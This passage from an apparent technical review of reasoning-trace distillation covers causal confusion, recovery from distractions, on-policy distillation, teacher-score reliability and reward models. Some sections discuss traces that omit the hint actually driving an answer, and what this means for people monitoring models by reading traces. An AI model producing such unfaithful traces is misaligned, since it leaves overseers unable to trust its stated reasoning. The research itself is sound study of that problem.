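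However, altering the trace changed the distilled students' accuracy in 17 of the table's 18 cases, all except one logic task for the Llama student, so the table doesn't show that they ignore their traces. They missed the ideal graph because the wrong hint affected them in 9 of the 18 cases. The result is favorable to distillation on the question of whether students bypass the trace.

The counts also depend heavily on the cut-off for statistical significance. The wrong hint reduced the 32-billion-parameter student's accuracy on multiplication problems by 2.3 percent, which was significant and ruled out a chain. On addition problems, accuracy fell by 2.2 percent, but addition still counts as a chain because the drop was not significant. Effects of this size can account for a difference between three chains and five.

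All three students were trained on R1's traces, so these tests can compare teacher and student, as a test for causal confusion must. The hint affected R1 in one of six tasks and the students in half of theirs. But it also affected Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which wasn't trained on R1's traces, in three tasks, and the average effect was larger than on the distilled model (5.3 percent against 2.5 percent). The students therefore probably didn't learn this weakness from R1's traces.

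Fu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, rewarding only correct answers to mathematics problems. The number of chains rose from one to four, with gains in logic tasks that the training hadn't covered. The trace's average effect fell slightly, from 61.2 to 58.7 percent, but the model mostly became harder to mislead. The effect of the wrong hint fell from 11.2 to 1.5 percent in one set of logic problems, although it rose from 7.2 to 20.4 percent in addition problems.

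Fu and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring reliance on a nuisance feature. They added irrelevant numbers to the MATH500 problems, such as "given that a = 7 and b = −5" in a problem that uses neither. They then trained one version of Qwen2.5-3B by distillation and another by reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics dataset. The distilled version did better on the original problems, but the reinforcement learning version did better on the altered ones. They infer that much of what distillation adds is reliance on spurious features. That is plausible, but they don't report how the teacher performs on the altered problems, so the student may have copied the weakness from the teacher.

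### Asking for the answer early

Another way to measure dependence is to interrupt the model. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions, mostly about common sense, law-school logic and science. Each model had to choose an option before it wrote anything and again after every reasoning step. Each time, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to its final answer.

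Distilled models ended with a different answer from their first one in 65 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for instruction-tuned models and 24 percent for models trained by reinforcement learning. In the distilled models, the probability of the final answer often jumped near the end of the trace, frequently at the last step. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that distilled students generally pick an answer first and then write a trace to go with it.

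Part of the difference may come from the test. A student that has learned to write a long trace before every answer is not used to answering immediately, and the distilled models were much less certain at the start than the others. Still, a student that answers badly without its trace has no good shortcut to rely on.

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-8B before and after distillation on a DeepSeek model's solutions to medical exam questions. Comparing a model with itself removes most of the differences that exist between separate models. Distillation made the student less committed at the outset, lowering the probability of its answer before the trace from 0.75 to 0.64. Partway through the trace, the probability fell to 0.49 in the distilled model, compared with 0.69 in the original, and the distilled model settled on its answer slightly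 later.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Fu and colleagues, in which models trained by reinforcement learning looked best. One test leaves out the trace to see whether the model needs it, and the other corrupts the trace to see whether the model follows it. QwQ can often answer a commonsense question without a trace, but it can still go wrong when somebody puts false statements into one.

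### Changing the evidence

A student can also depend fully on its trace and still ignore what it should be reasoning about. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* with questions about scientific papers. They kept each question the same but edited the paper to support a different answer, for example by changing one reported value wherever it appeared. The model then wrote a new response using the edited paper. If the model had answered correctly from the original paper and gave the same answer for the edited one, they call this evidence bypass.

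| Training of Qwen3-4B | Correct on the original paper (%) | Correct on the edited paper (%) | Evidence bypass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
| Teacher's traces | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |

Every kind of training improved the ordinary score and made the student less responsive to the evidence. Xu and colleagues also measured which answers the original model preferred when it couldn't see the paper. On-policy distillation increased bypass by about 5 points where that preference was weakest and by about 20 where it was strongest.

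This resembles the brake-light example, because the paper and the student's existing belief usually support the same answer in the training data. Xu and colleagues recover part of the lost accuracy by training on pairs of papers that support different answers.

The student can take this shortcut and still use its trace. When it writes a new trace for the edited paper, its old belief may shape the trace, and the answer may then follow from what it wrote. Replacing the trace would show that the answer depends strongly on it, and the interruption test might show the answer emerging gradually, but neither test would show that the paper had little influence.

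### Recovering from a distraction

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) provides evidence on the claim about drift by deliberately putting 15 models off their usual path. Li and Goyal took problems that a model could already solve and cut its trace off at some point. They then added "Wait. Let me think" and the opening fifth of a trace the same model had written for a different problem, and had the model continue from there. If it carried on with the inserted text, it would solve the wrong problem.

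On 200 mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the models recovered 74.9 percent of the time on average. Ordinary test scores hardly predicted which models recovered most often, as a selection of the results shows.

| Model | Average on mathematics tests (%) | Recovery (%) | Recovery when the distraction comes first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 95.2 | 89.0 |
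| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 18.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 21.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 53.0 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 16.5 |

A model that fails this test depends too much on its trace. The original question is still in the prefix, but the model follows the latest text instead. The first paragraph of the original trace restates the problem. When Li and Goyal kept that paragraph before the distraction, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's recovery in the last column rose from 21.0 to 74.5 percent. The restatement adds no information, but it puts the question into the trace, where the model seems more likely to use it.

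To find out where the weakness comes from, Li and Goyal trained small Qwen2.5 models on traces from three teachers with similar test scores. AM-Thinking-32B recovers badly, while QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B recover much better. Even though all the training traces reached the correct answer, the students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered significantly less often than the other students. They did about as well on ordinary problems.

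Li and Goyal conclude that the vulnerability comes from the teacher's style of reasoning, not from any errors. They don't identify which feature of the traces passes it on. Perhaps this teacher rarely leaves a line of thought to return to the question, so its students see few examples of this. The vulnerability isn't causal confusion, because the teacher has it too.

Students don't simply inherit their teacher's level, either. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from QwQ-32B and recovers more often than its teacher does, on the same problems.

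Reinforcement learning closed the gap when applied to the students of AM-Thinking-32B, raising recovery by 15 to 29 points while improving ordinary scores by only 5 to 8. Li and Goyal suggest that this is because imitation shows a student only successful attempts, whereas reinforcement learning lets it make mistakes and rewards it for recovering. The same reasoning led to DAgger. But AM-Thinking-32B had itself gone through reinforcement learning after distillation, so reinforcement learning doesn't always close the gap.

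### Using someone else's correct steps

Li and Goyal also tried the opposite test, giving models the first 20 to 80 percent of a stronger model's correct trace on problems they rarely solved (at most one success in eight attempts). On the mathematics problems that all ten tested models found this hard, no model solved more than 9.2 percent with this help.

On each model's own set of hard problems, the average was 26.7 percent, but that overstates the benefit because the borrowed text already contained the answer in 18.6 percent of cases. Some models rejected a correct answer they had been given and went on to a wrong one. Having the student's own teacher write the opening didn't help, at least for Qwen3-1.7B.

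Many students apparently can't carry out the remaining steps even when they start from correct text, sometimes written by their own teacher, so exposure bias can't fully explain these failures. This supports the claim that a student can learn what a trace looks like without learning to carry out its steps, though a student that had learned nothing from the teacher would fail too.

### Measuring which traces a student can finish

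Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, turned the same idea into a measurement that a developer can make before training. They show a student the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of a correct solution and have it write four continuations from each point. The recovery score of student s on solution y is the share of these 12 attempts that reach the correct answer:

$$R_s(y) = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{f \in \{0.25,\,0.5,\,0.75\}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{4} V_{f,k},$$

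where V is 1 if attempt k from fraction f succeeds and 0 if it fails. A student that succeeds once from the first quarter, twice from the first half and four times from the first three quarters scores 7/12, or 58 percent.

They applied this to 1,000 solutions and three sizes of Qwen3. Half of the solutions were "fragile", meaning the smallest student was unlikely to reach their answers, and the other half were "robust".

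| Student | All solutions (%) | Fragile (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 71.0 | 48.0 | 94.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 85.5 | 72.5 | 98.4 |
| 4 billion | 91.9 | 84.8 | 99.1 |

For the smallest student, the gap between robust and fragile solutions was 65.7 points when it was given a quarter of the solution and 23.4 points when it was given three quarters. Drift would produce this pattern, because a shorter opening leaves more text for the student to write, but so would a lack of ability.

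The score has no baseline in which the student gets no opening, so a high value may only mean that the student could solve the problem unaided. Two simple measures, the student's prior chance of success and the length of the solution, account for about 60 percent of the variation. Some of the narrowing in the table also results from how the researchers chose the fragile solutions, which they picked for being hard for the smallest student in particular.

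Li and colleagues use the score to decide how to train. The ordinary loss raises the probability of the one token that the teacher wrote. A more expensive alternative, reverse KL, compares the student's probabilities p with the teacher's probabilities q over the whole vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

If the teacher could equally well have written "So" or "Thus", the ordinary loss favors the word the teacher happened to write, while reverse KL treats the two words equally. Both objectives here use the teacher's text.

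The two losses can push the student's probabilities in different directions. Li and colleagues measure this conflict on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite directions). For the smallest student, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, solutions with more conflict tended to have lower recovery (rank correlation −0.52). For the largest student, the correlation was only −0.08.

They therefore recommend spending the extra compute on reverse KL when a student's recovery varies widely between solutions and the hard ones show high conflict. If recovery is high on all solutions, training that uses less compute should be enough. Developers could also rewrite the solutions that a student can't finish or break them into smaller steps.

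The training results partly support this advice. Reverse KL raised the smallest student's score on olympiad problems by 4.3 points and the next smallest's by 2.6, but it didn't change the score of the student with 4 billion parameters and slightly lowered that of one with 8 billion. These figures compare each student with itself before training, not with the same student after ordinary imitation. The researchers updated all the parameters of the two smaller students but used a lighter method for the two larger ones, which might explain why the benefit disappeared. A separate experiment compared the two losses directly, and reverse KL beat ordinary imitation by 15.8 points with fragile solutions and 8.8 with stable ones.

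### Knowing the answer early

One reasonable objection to treating dependence on the trace as a standard of good reasoning is that a trace can be sound even when the answer doesn't depend on it. For example, someone who knows by heart that 17 × 23 is 391 can still write out the multiplication correctly. They would give the same answer without the working, but anyone who doubts the answer can use the working to check it.

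Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that a trace may describe a model's internal reasoning accurately without influencing the answer, and that a model may consider alternatives before confirming its first choice. The models trained by reinforcement learning seldom changed their answers, but when they did, they were more likely than instruction-tuned models to be correcting a mistake. An answer may also have two sufficient causes. If a model can reach 391 either from its trace or directly, removing the trace won't change the answer, even if the model had used it.

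A trace can also influence the answer while omitting a reason for it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added misleading hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain option, and examined cases where the model switched to that option. In two of the distilled models, traces that never acknowledged the hint still led the model step by step toward the hinted answer. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, confidence in that answer was high from the start, even when the trace acknowledged the hint, so some of these traces included the reason for the answer but had little influence on it.

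The objection therefore holds for a reader who only wants to know whether an answer is right. In mathematics, a valid derivation shows that it is, however the model produced it. But a reader who wants to know why a model recommended one treatment over another needs the trace to include what influenced the recommendation, and none of the tests of dependence can show on its own that it does.

### Reading a distilled model's trace

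Evidence that the trace influences the answer is good news for people who monitor a distilled model by reading its traces, because they could learn little about what the model will do from a trace with no influence. A trace that influences the answer can still be incorrect, as Puduppully and colleagues showed with word problems.

In a medical student model studied by Jiang and colleagues, distillation made the answers more accurate but also increased the share of reasoning steps with factual errors. Accuracy rose from 74.7 to 84.4 percent when the model took the most common of 64 answers. Another language model, judging one step at a time, found factual errors in 30.6 percent of the student's steps before distillation and 50.3 percent after, compared with 17.3 percent of the teacher's. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their source also found the fewest errors in the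 teacher's steps (2.4 percent), more in the student's before distillation (27.4 percent) and the most after it (40.7 percent).

This result fits the claim about copied form better than any other result on trained students. The student learned to write like an expert but often got the medical facts wrong in a way the teacher did not. Its score could still improve because most of the gain came from questions where the right option had already been its second most common choice, so a small shift in probability was enough to put that option first.

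Keeping only traces with correct answers wouldn't solve the problem. On questions the student got right both before and after distillation, the error rate rose from 22.1 to 37.5 percent. The student hedged about as often as before, so a reader could not have told from its wording that its steps had become less reliable.

The effect was smaller in students with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and it didn't appear on a set of school science questions, where explanations are short and closely tied to the answer. Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker at medicine, was an exception and made fewer errors per step after distillation.

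When the model works from a document, a monitor can repeat Xu and colleagues' test by changing the fact that should decide the answer and running the model again. If the answer stays the same, the document didn't determine it, no matter how often the trace cites the document.

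## Training the student on its own attempts

A student that writes "Yes, that's right" after every check needs training examples in which that reply is wrong. The teacher seldom makes mistakes, so its traces contain few such examples. In the earlier example, the reply would be wrong in 40 of the student's own 100 solutions but only 5 of the teacher's.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own traces. The student generates a solution, the teacher assigns each token a probability given the text before it, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The updated student then generates new solutions. This is close to DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert labels the states the learner reaches. Lu names DAgger as an inspiration.

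### Scoring one token

Let pₜ be the student's probabilities for the token at position t, and qₜ the teacher's, both given the question and the text so far. Off-policy and on-policy distillation minimise

$$L_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t), \qquad L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t).$$

The subscript of E shows that the teacher writes the text y in L_off and the student writes it in L_on. L_off uses forward KL, which weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, while L_on swaps the two distributions to give reverse KL, which weights tokens by the student's. The usual trace distillation loss uses only the token the teacher wrote, but on average it equals L_off plus a constant.

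Suppose the student has written "17 × 23 = 381. Wait, let me check." These are the invented probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| "20" (starts a new calculation) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| "Yes" | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| "Hmm" | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The forward KL is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.10) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.85), or about 1.06. The reverse KL is 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.25) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.70), or about 0.85. "Hmm" adds nothing to either because both models give it the same probability.

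Lu scores only the token the student wrote, using ln(q/p). "Yes" would get −1.22 and "20" would get +1.95, so training makes "Yes" less likely here and "20" more likely.

The direction of the KL matters most when the teacher has several good options. If the teacher starts with each of two methods half the time, and the student uses one of them 98 percent of the time, the forward KL is 1.27 and the reverse KL is 0.60. Reverse KL penalizes a small student less for settling on the one method it can carry out. But a student learns from reverse KL only when its own writing is scored. If it gave "20" a probability of one in a million, it would almost never write it and so almost never be rewarded for it. This is one reason developers usually train on the teacher's traces first.

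### Lower cost and higher scores

Two methods from 2023 brought this kind of training to language models. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, describe GKD as mixing the student's text with fixed examples under a choice of losses, and MiniLLM as using reverse KL to reduce exposure bias. Lu's post of October 2025 then made the case for on-policy distillation on grounds of cost. It cites these results from the developers of Qwen3:

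| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

In Lu's own experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 60 percent on AIME 2024 after training on 400,000 teacher-written solutions. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70 percent. Lu estimates that reaching 70 percent by training on more teacher-written solutions would have taken about 2 million solutions and 9 to 30 times as much computation. That estimate extends a trend line well beyond the data.

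Lu also trained a student on a single calculus problem, scoring 5,120 of its attempts, and the student came close to its teacher's result on AIME 2024. One problem can't teach much mathematics, and the teacher was the same base model after reinforcement learning, so the student probably learned a general way of working that its existing knowledge could support.

By 2026, several large developers had adopted the method. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, list GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models that used it to combine several specialised teachers.

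Accuracy could rise because a student has stopped relying on nuisance features, or because it calculates better or drifts less. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the injected-error test of Kou and colleagues to two students, one trained on the teacher's text and one on its own. If on-policy training taught the second student when to write "Wait", the gap between how often it writes the word after wrong steps and after correct steps should be larger than the first student's.

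Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, at least measured behavior as well as accuracy. They compressed models to an average of fewer than three bits per weight, which damages long reasoning in particular. These are the results for the smallest model on MATH500, with the first two columns based on a sample of 200 problems:

| | Ends in a loop (%) | Runs out of tokens (%) | Correct (%) |
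|---|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 12 | 27 | 27.2 |
| Compressed, trained on fixed text | 70 | 95 | 10.4 |
| Then trained on its own text | 17 | 53 | 24.2 |

This is good evidence that training on the student's own text repairs drift. But Chen and colleagues also rewarded correct answers during that training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the teacher's scores alone. Their student also began as a damaged copy of a working model, and its errors came from lost precision, so a student that had learned the wrong features might respond differently.

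### A teacher that reads the student's mistakes

A teacher model computes its probabilities for the next token from the student's earlier words, including the mistakes. It therefore can't ignore those words the way DAgger's driver can ignore the brake light when labelling a frame.

In Lu's example, the student has to work out how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treats the problem as arithmetic and gives another number. The teacher, which can solve the problem, gives low scores to the words that begin the wrong line of thought. It doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, because it follows from what the student had already written.

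This is useful for finding where the reasoning went wrong, but it also means that a teacher may give a high probability to a bad step because it fits the bad steps before it. In the multiplication example, if the teacher treated the student's 381 as reliable, it would favor "Yes" too, and training would strengthen the empty check. According to *RISE* (2026), the teacher's probabilities on unfamiliar text reflect how it would continue, not whether the student's reasoning is sound. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) says this can make the teacher's feedback less useful on text sampled from the student.

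Ding and Zhang tried to measure how often the teacher's score is misleading. They took one correct and one incorrect solution by Qwen3-1.7B to each of 500 problems and looked at the teacher's scores for the tokens of the final answer. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative for a correct answer or positive for an incorrect one. A teacher with 4 billion parameters got 30.6 percent of the scores wrong. The largest teacher, with 235 billion parameters, got 50.6 percent wrong because it gave nearly every answer a negative score.

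These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Lu's example suggests that a teacher's score is least informative at the final answer. The count also doesn't reflect the size of the score. If the student gives its answer a probability of 0.999 and the teacher gives it 0.99, the score is negative but almost zero.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*. They took a fixed set of the student's attempts, some correct and some not, and checked whether the teacher scored the correct ones higher. The teacher was a copy of the student that was given extra information. Its scores agreed best with correctness when it was given two successful attempts and one failed attempt at the same problem.

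### Improvement without a teacher

Ding and Zhang's other results raise the question of whether the student needs the teacher's scores at all. They trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B only on attempts with misleading scores for the answer, another only on the remaining attempts, and a third on both. All three improved by about the same amount. Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and gave a fixed penalty of −0.5 to the 20 percent of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probabilities. This worked as well on AIME 2024 as the scores of a 4-billion-parameter teacher. A fixed reward of +0.2 for the same tokens made the student's output collapse into nonsense.

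With a refinement that penalises tokens more where the student is uncertain, the student reached 48.85 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 32.08 percent for on-policy distillation and 13.44 percent before training. It also used "wait" and "but" more often. This training included no signal from a teacher about when a check was needed, so neither higher accuracy nor more frequent use of these words shows that a student has learned what causes its teacher to check.

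The student may have had much of this ability from the start. Ding and Zhang trained it with its thinking mode off, but with the mode on, it scored 46.56 percent before this training. The training may therefore mainly have led it to reason at length with the mode off. Most of the improvement disappeared when they excluded from training the positions where words such as "wait" were among the likely choices. Those positions evidently matter, but excluding them also removes training on the other words the student could have written there.

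Students with more to learn may depend more on the teacher, since a fixed penalty can't give them new abilities. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation works when the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities the student lacks.

### Going back to the last good step

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compare this difficulty with ordinary exposure bias in *Backtracking When It Strays*. They call it reversed exposure bias because here the teacher has to deal with text it would not have written.

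Their evidence for the reversed bias is weaker than it looks. They found that the student was consistently more confident than the teacher in the tokens the student had written. But the average difference between the two log probabilities is the reverse KL, which is never negative, so any two different models would show this on average. They also found that the teacher's predictions after its own text and after the student's text grew further apart as the text got longer. This could happen however well the teacher judges the two texts, because solutions that have reached different points need different next words.

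The MOTAB method lets the student make mistakes but has the teacher continue only from text that the teacher still rates as plausible. For example, the student might write "20 × 23 = 460", "3 × 23 = 79" and "460 − 79 = 381", where the second step is wrong because 3 × 23 is 69.

1. The teacher computes its average probability per token for each step, using a geometric mean. Say these are 0.90, 0.35 and 0.20.
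2. Each step has to reach a minimum, which is lower where the teacher itself is uncertain. If the minimum is 0.30, the third step fails.
3. The program looks back for the largest drop, which is between 0.90 and 0.35, and so identifies the second step as the source of the trouble.
4. The teacher continues from just before that step and writes "3 × 23 = 69", followed by 391.
5. The training example contains the student's three steps, then a word such as "However", then the teacher's correction.

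The student then learns from these examples through ordinary supervised training. Unlike the teacher's own traces, they contain the student's mistakes followed by corrections. "However" appears only after the teacher has found a step improbable, so it should carry more information than a "Wait" that usually precedes a confirmation. But a step can be improbable because of its wording rather than its content, and Wang and colleagues don't report whether their students write "However" mainly after real errors.

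The experiments compared MOTAB with ordinary trace distillation and with SKD, in which the teacher replaces unlikely parts of the student's text as they appear. The student was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the scores are averages over MATH500 and two years of AIME.

| Teacher | Ordinary distillation | Best version of SKD | MOTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 52.77 | 59.37 | 66.64 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.28 | 75.12 | 77.62 |

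The comparison with on-policy distillation is closer. With a smaller teacher and student, MOTAB scored 33.75 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 32.91 for on-policy distillation. The scores were 31.67 and 30.41 on AIME 2025, and 79.0 and 79.2 on MATH500. If unreliable judgments did serious damage, a method designed to avoid them should have scored clearly higher. MOTAB also uses less memory, and its teacher and student don't need to share a vocabulary.

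It is also uncertain how much the student gains from seeing its own mistakes. When Wang and colleagues left the flawed steps out of the training examples, the student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 34.17 to 32.08 percent, a difference of 5 correct solutions in 240 attempts.

### Tuning the ordinary method

Xie and colleagues argue that much of the reported advantage of on-policy training comes from comparing it with badly tuned alternatives. They used reinforcement learning to train several specialists from one base model, then tried to combine the specialists' skills in a student that started from the same base model. One set of specialists covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. Another covered three tasks that need many steps of interaction, such as online shopping.

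For Qwen3-8B, training on the specialists' recorded solutions recovered 98.2 percent of their improvement on the first set and 99.0 percent on the second. On-policy distillation recovered 97.9 and 99.3 percent. It took 383 GPU hours on the first set and 416 on the second, compared with 26 and 18 for training on recorded solutions. These figures exclude the one-time computation needed to record the specialists' solutions.

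This result depends on how ordinary training was set up. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was chosen separately for each method, and for ordinary training this choice alone changed the validation score by up to 11.3 points. Only successful solutions were kept. Without that filter, ordinary training recovered 6.5 to 7.0 points less, while on-policy training lost at most 1.6 points.

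They then repeated four published comparisons with these improvements. The table shows how many points on-policy distillation was ahead.

| Study and task | As published | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD, several skills | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD, grade-school mathematics | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD, household tasks in a text game | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD, competition mathematics | 6.0 | 0.1 |

In three of the four, Xie and colleagues chose settings using the same tests they report results on, which inflates the scores of whichever method they tuned most. On-policy distillation also stayed slightly ahead in every row. Still, an advantage that shrinks from 34 points to 3 can't have come mainly from showing the student its own mistakes.

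They also prove that the student's success rate differs from the teacher's by at most √(L/2), where L is the smaller of L_off and L_on, summed over the whole trace. If L is 0.02, the success rates differ by at most 10 points, even though the student writes its own text. For a trace of 1,000 tokens, an L of 0.02 requires an average loss of 0.00002 per token. At 0.001 per token, L is 1 and the limit is 71 points, which rules out very little.

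A student that starts from the same model as its teacher can represent the teacher's behavior exactly, so in principle it can reach such a low loss. Spencer and colleagues described this easy regime in control, where ordinary behavioral cloning works given enough data. A student much smaller than its teacher may be unable to reach that loss.

Xie and colleagues tested that case by training a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 8-billion-parameter teachers. On the interactive tasks, ordinary training recovered 99.3 percent of the teachers' improvement, while on-policy distillation recovered only 73.3 percent. But ordinary training lowered scores on other tasks by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation. The student might have learned habits that fitted only the training tasks, or it might have forgotten other skills. We can't determine from the scores which of these happened,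 or what the student relied on within the training tasks.

### Text the student can produce

A weak student may learn little from the teacher's text because the text is too unlike anything the student can write. This would be a simpler explanation for the student's failure than reliance on the wrong features.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long traces from QwQ with short solutions from an ordinary model, and solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. These are average scores on five mathematics tests:

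| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest students did better with short solutions and a small teacher, and the largest did better with long traces and a large teacher. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, better than with either kind alone.

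The words whose ranking changed most after training included "wait" and "But". A small student that picks up these words but can't detect errors would do worse with long traces, as in the example of the blind student. The results fit that explanation, but they would also be expected if small students just can't follow a long argument. Some small students may also have got stuck in loops, because Li and colleagues always had them choose the most probable token, the setting in which Pipis and colleagues saw the most loops. A small student that already specialised in mathematics lost much less from long traces, so part of the difficulty seems to be missing knowledge.

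In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied only the text of the solutions used for training, not the problems. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, attempted 100,000 problems eight times each, and the researchers kept one correct solution for each of the roughly 34,000 problems it solved. They also had GPT-5.2 revise these solutions or write new ones. Perplexity in the table measures how improbable the text is under the student model before training on these solutions.

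| Training text | Perplexity | Plain training (%) | Weighted training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 2.69 | 23.26 | 30.02 |
| Revised by GPT-5.2 | 1.85 | 19.60 | 34.06 |
| Student's own | 1.52 | 22.74 | 37.06 |
| Revised by GPT-5.2 in the student's style | 1.78 | – | 38.21 |
| Revised by Qwen2.5-Math-72B in the student's style | 1.46 | – | 39.12 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that a student learns best from text close to its own. They base this on results from weighted training, which multiplies each token's influence by the probability the student assigns to it. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a hundredth of its usual influence, so the student is bound to learn less from unfamiliar text under this method. With plain training, solutions written by GPT-5.2 produced slightly better results than the student's own.

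The effect of style is more convincing because GPT-5.2 made both sets of revisions. Asking it to keep the student's style raised the score from 34.06 to 38.21 percent. Its usual revisions replaced loosely spaced text with dense mathematical notation, and much of the student's early loss came from predicting that notation. Perplexity doesn't explain the result very well, though, since it fell only from 1.85 to 1.78.

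The compatibility and exposure bias explanations imply much the same training, on text like the student's own, but for different reasons. If the student needed to practise recovering from its mistakes, correct solutions would help less, since they contain few mistakes. The student's own correct solutions helped a great deal in the weighted training, which supports the compatibility explanation.

A student's own text might also be safer to learn from because whatever led the student to write "Wait" was something it could compute. Its traces therefore don't depend on an error-detecting ability that only the teacher has. Filtering for correct answers brings back one hidden cause, because only lucky guesses survive the filter and the student writes each guess without that information. Qian and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't test whether their students relied less on layout or marker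 words.

### Rewarding the final answer

When no expert was available, de Haan and colleagues chose among policies by the reward each one earned. Reinforcement learning on final answers does something similar with a language model, because it raises the probability of attempts that reach the correct answer.

GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same problem. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so an empty "Wait" in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. If all 8 attempts succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the student learns nothing from that group.

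The credit for an irrelevant word tends to cancel out over many attempts, because the word also appears in failures. Training makes words that lower accuracy less likely and useful steps more likely. Suppose the student gets 40 of 100 first results wrong. If it always writes "Yes, that's right", it scores 60 percent. If it recalculates and corrects half of its errors, it scores 80 percent. The reward therefore favors real checking, provided the student sometimes does it by chance. This may be why "Wait" almost disappeared from the small model that Kou and colleagues trained, while its accuracy rose.

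Running the student is also a kind of intervention, because the student's own choices now determine the prefix. A feature that accompanied good steps only because the teacher wrote both may no longer accompany them. If relying on that feature leads to wrong answers, the student receives less reward. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning made models harder to mislead with wrong hints.

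But a reward for correct answers can expose only the mistakes that change the answer. If "how many ways" always appears with the same method in the training problems, a student that chooses the method from the phrase will get full reward. So will a student that finds the answer directly, however poor its written steps are. In the random-wall mazes, reinforcement learning made most of the traces accompanying correct answers invalid. De Haan and colleagues could see which inputs their chosen mask had kept, but reinforcement learning changes all of the student's parameters at once and leaves no record of which inputs the student uses.

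Many tasks have no program that can check the answer, so developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. That model can also become causally confused, as the driver's imitator did in the brake light example. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien et al., 2022) found that learned rewards could predict held-out preferences almost perfectly and still produce poor policies. Irrelevant features that correlated with people's preferences made this worse.

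Reward models for mathematics may also respond to presentation. The one that Qian and colleagues used gave its highest average score, 1.88, to the solutions written by GPT-5.2 and its lowest, 1.37, to the revisions from which the student learned most in weighted training. GPT-5.2's reasoning may have been better, so these scores don't prove that the reward model was responding to presentation. Testing that would require changing only the notation of the solutions and checking whether their scores changed.

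## Counterfactual questions to the teacher and removal of misleading tokens

DAgger and on-policy training break a misleading correlation only if the student's own mistakes happen to disturb it. A developer who already suspects a particular feature can change it directly and see how the teacher responds. For a language model, such a targeted query would have four steps:

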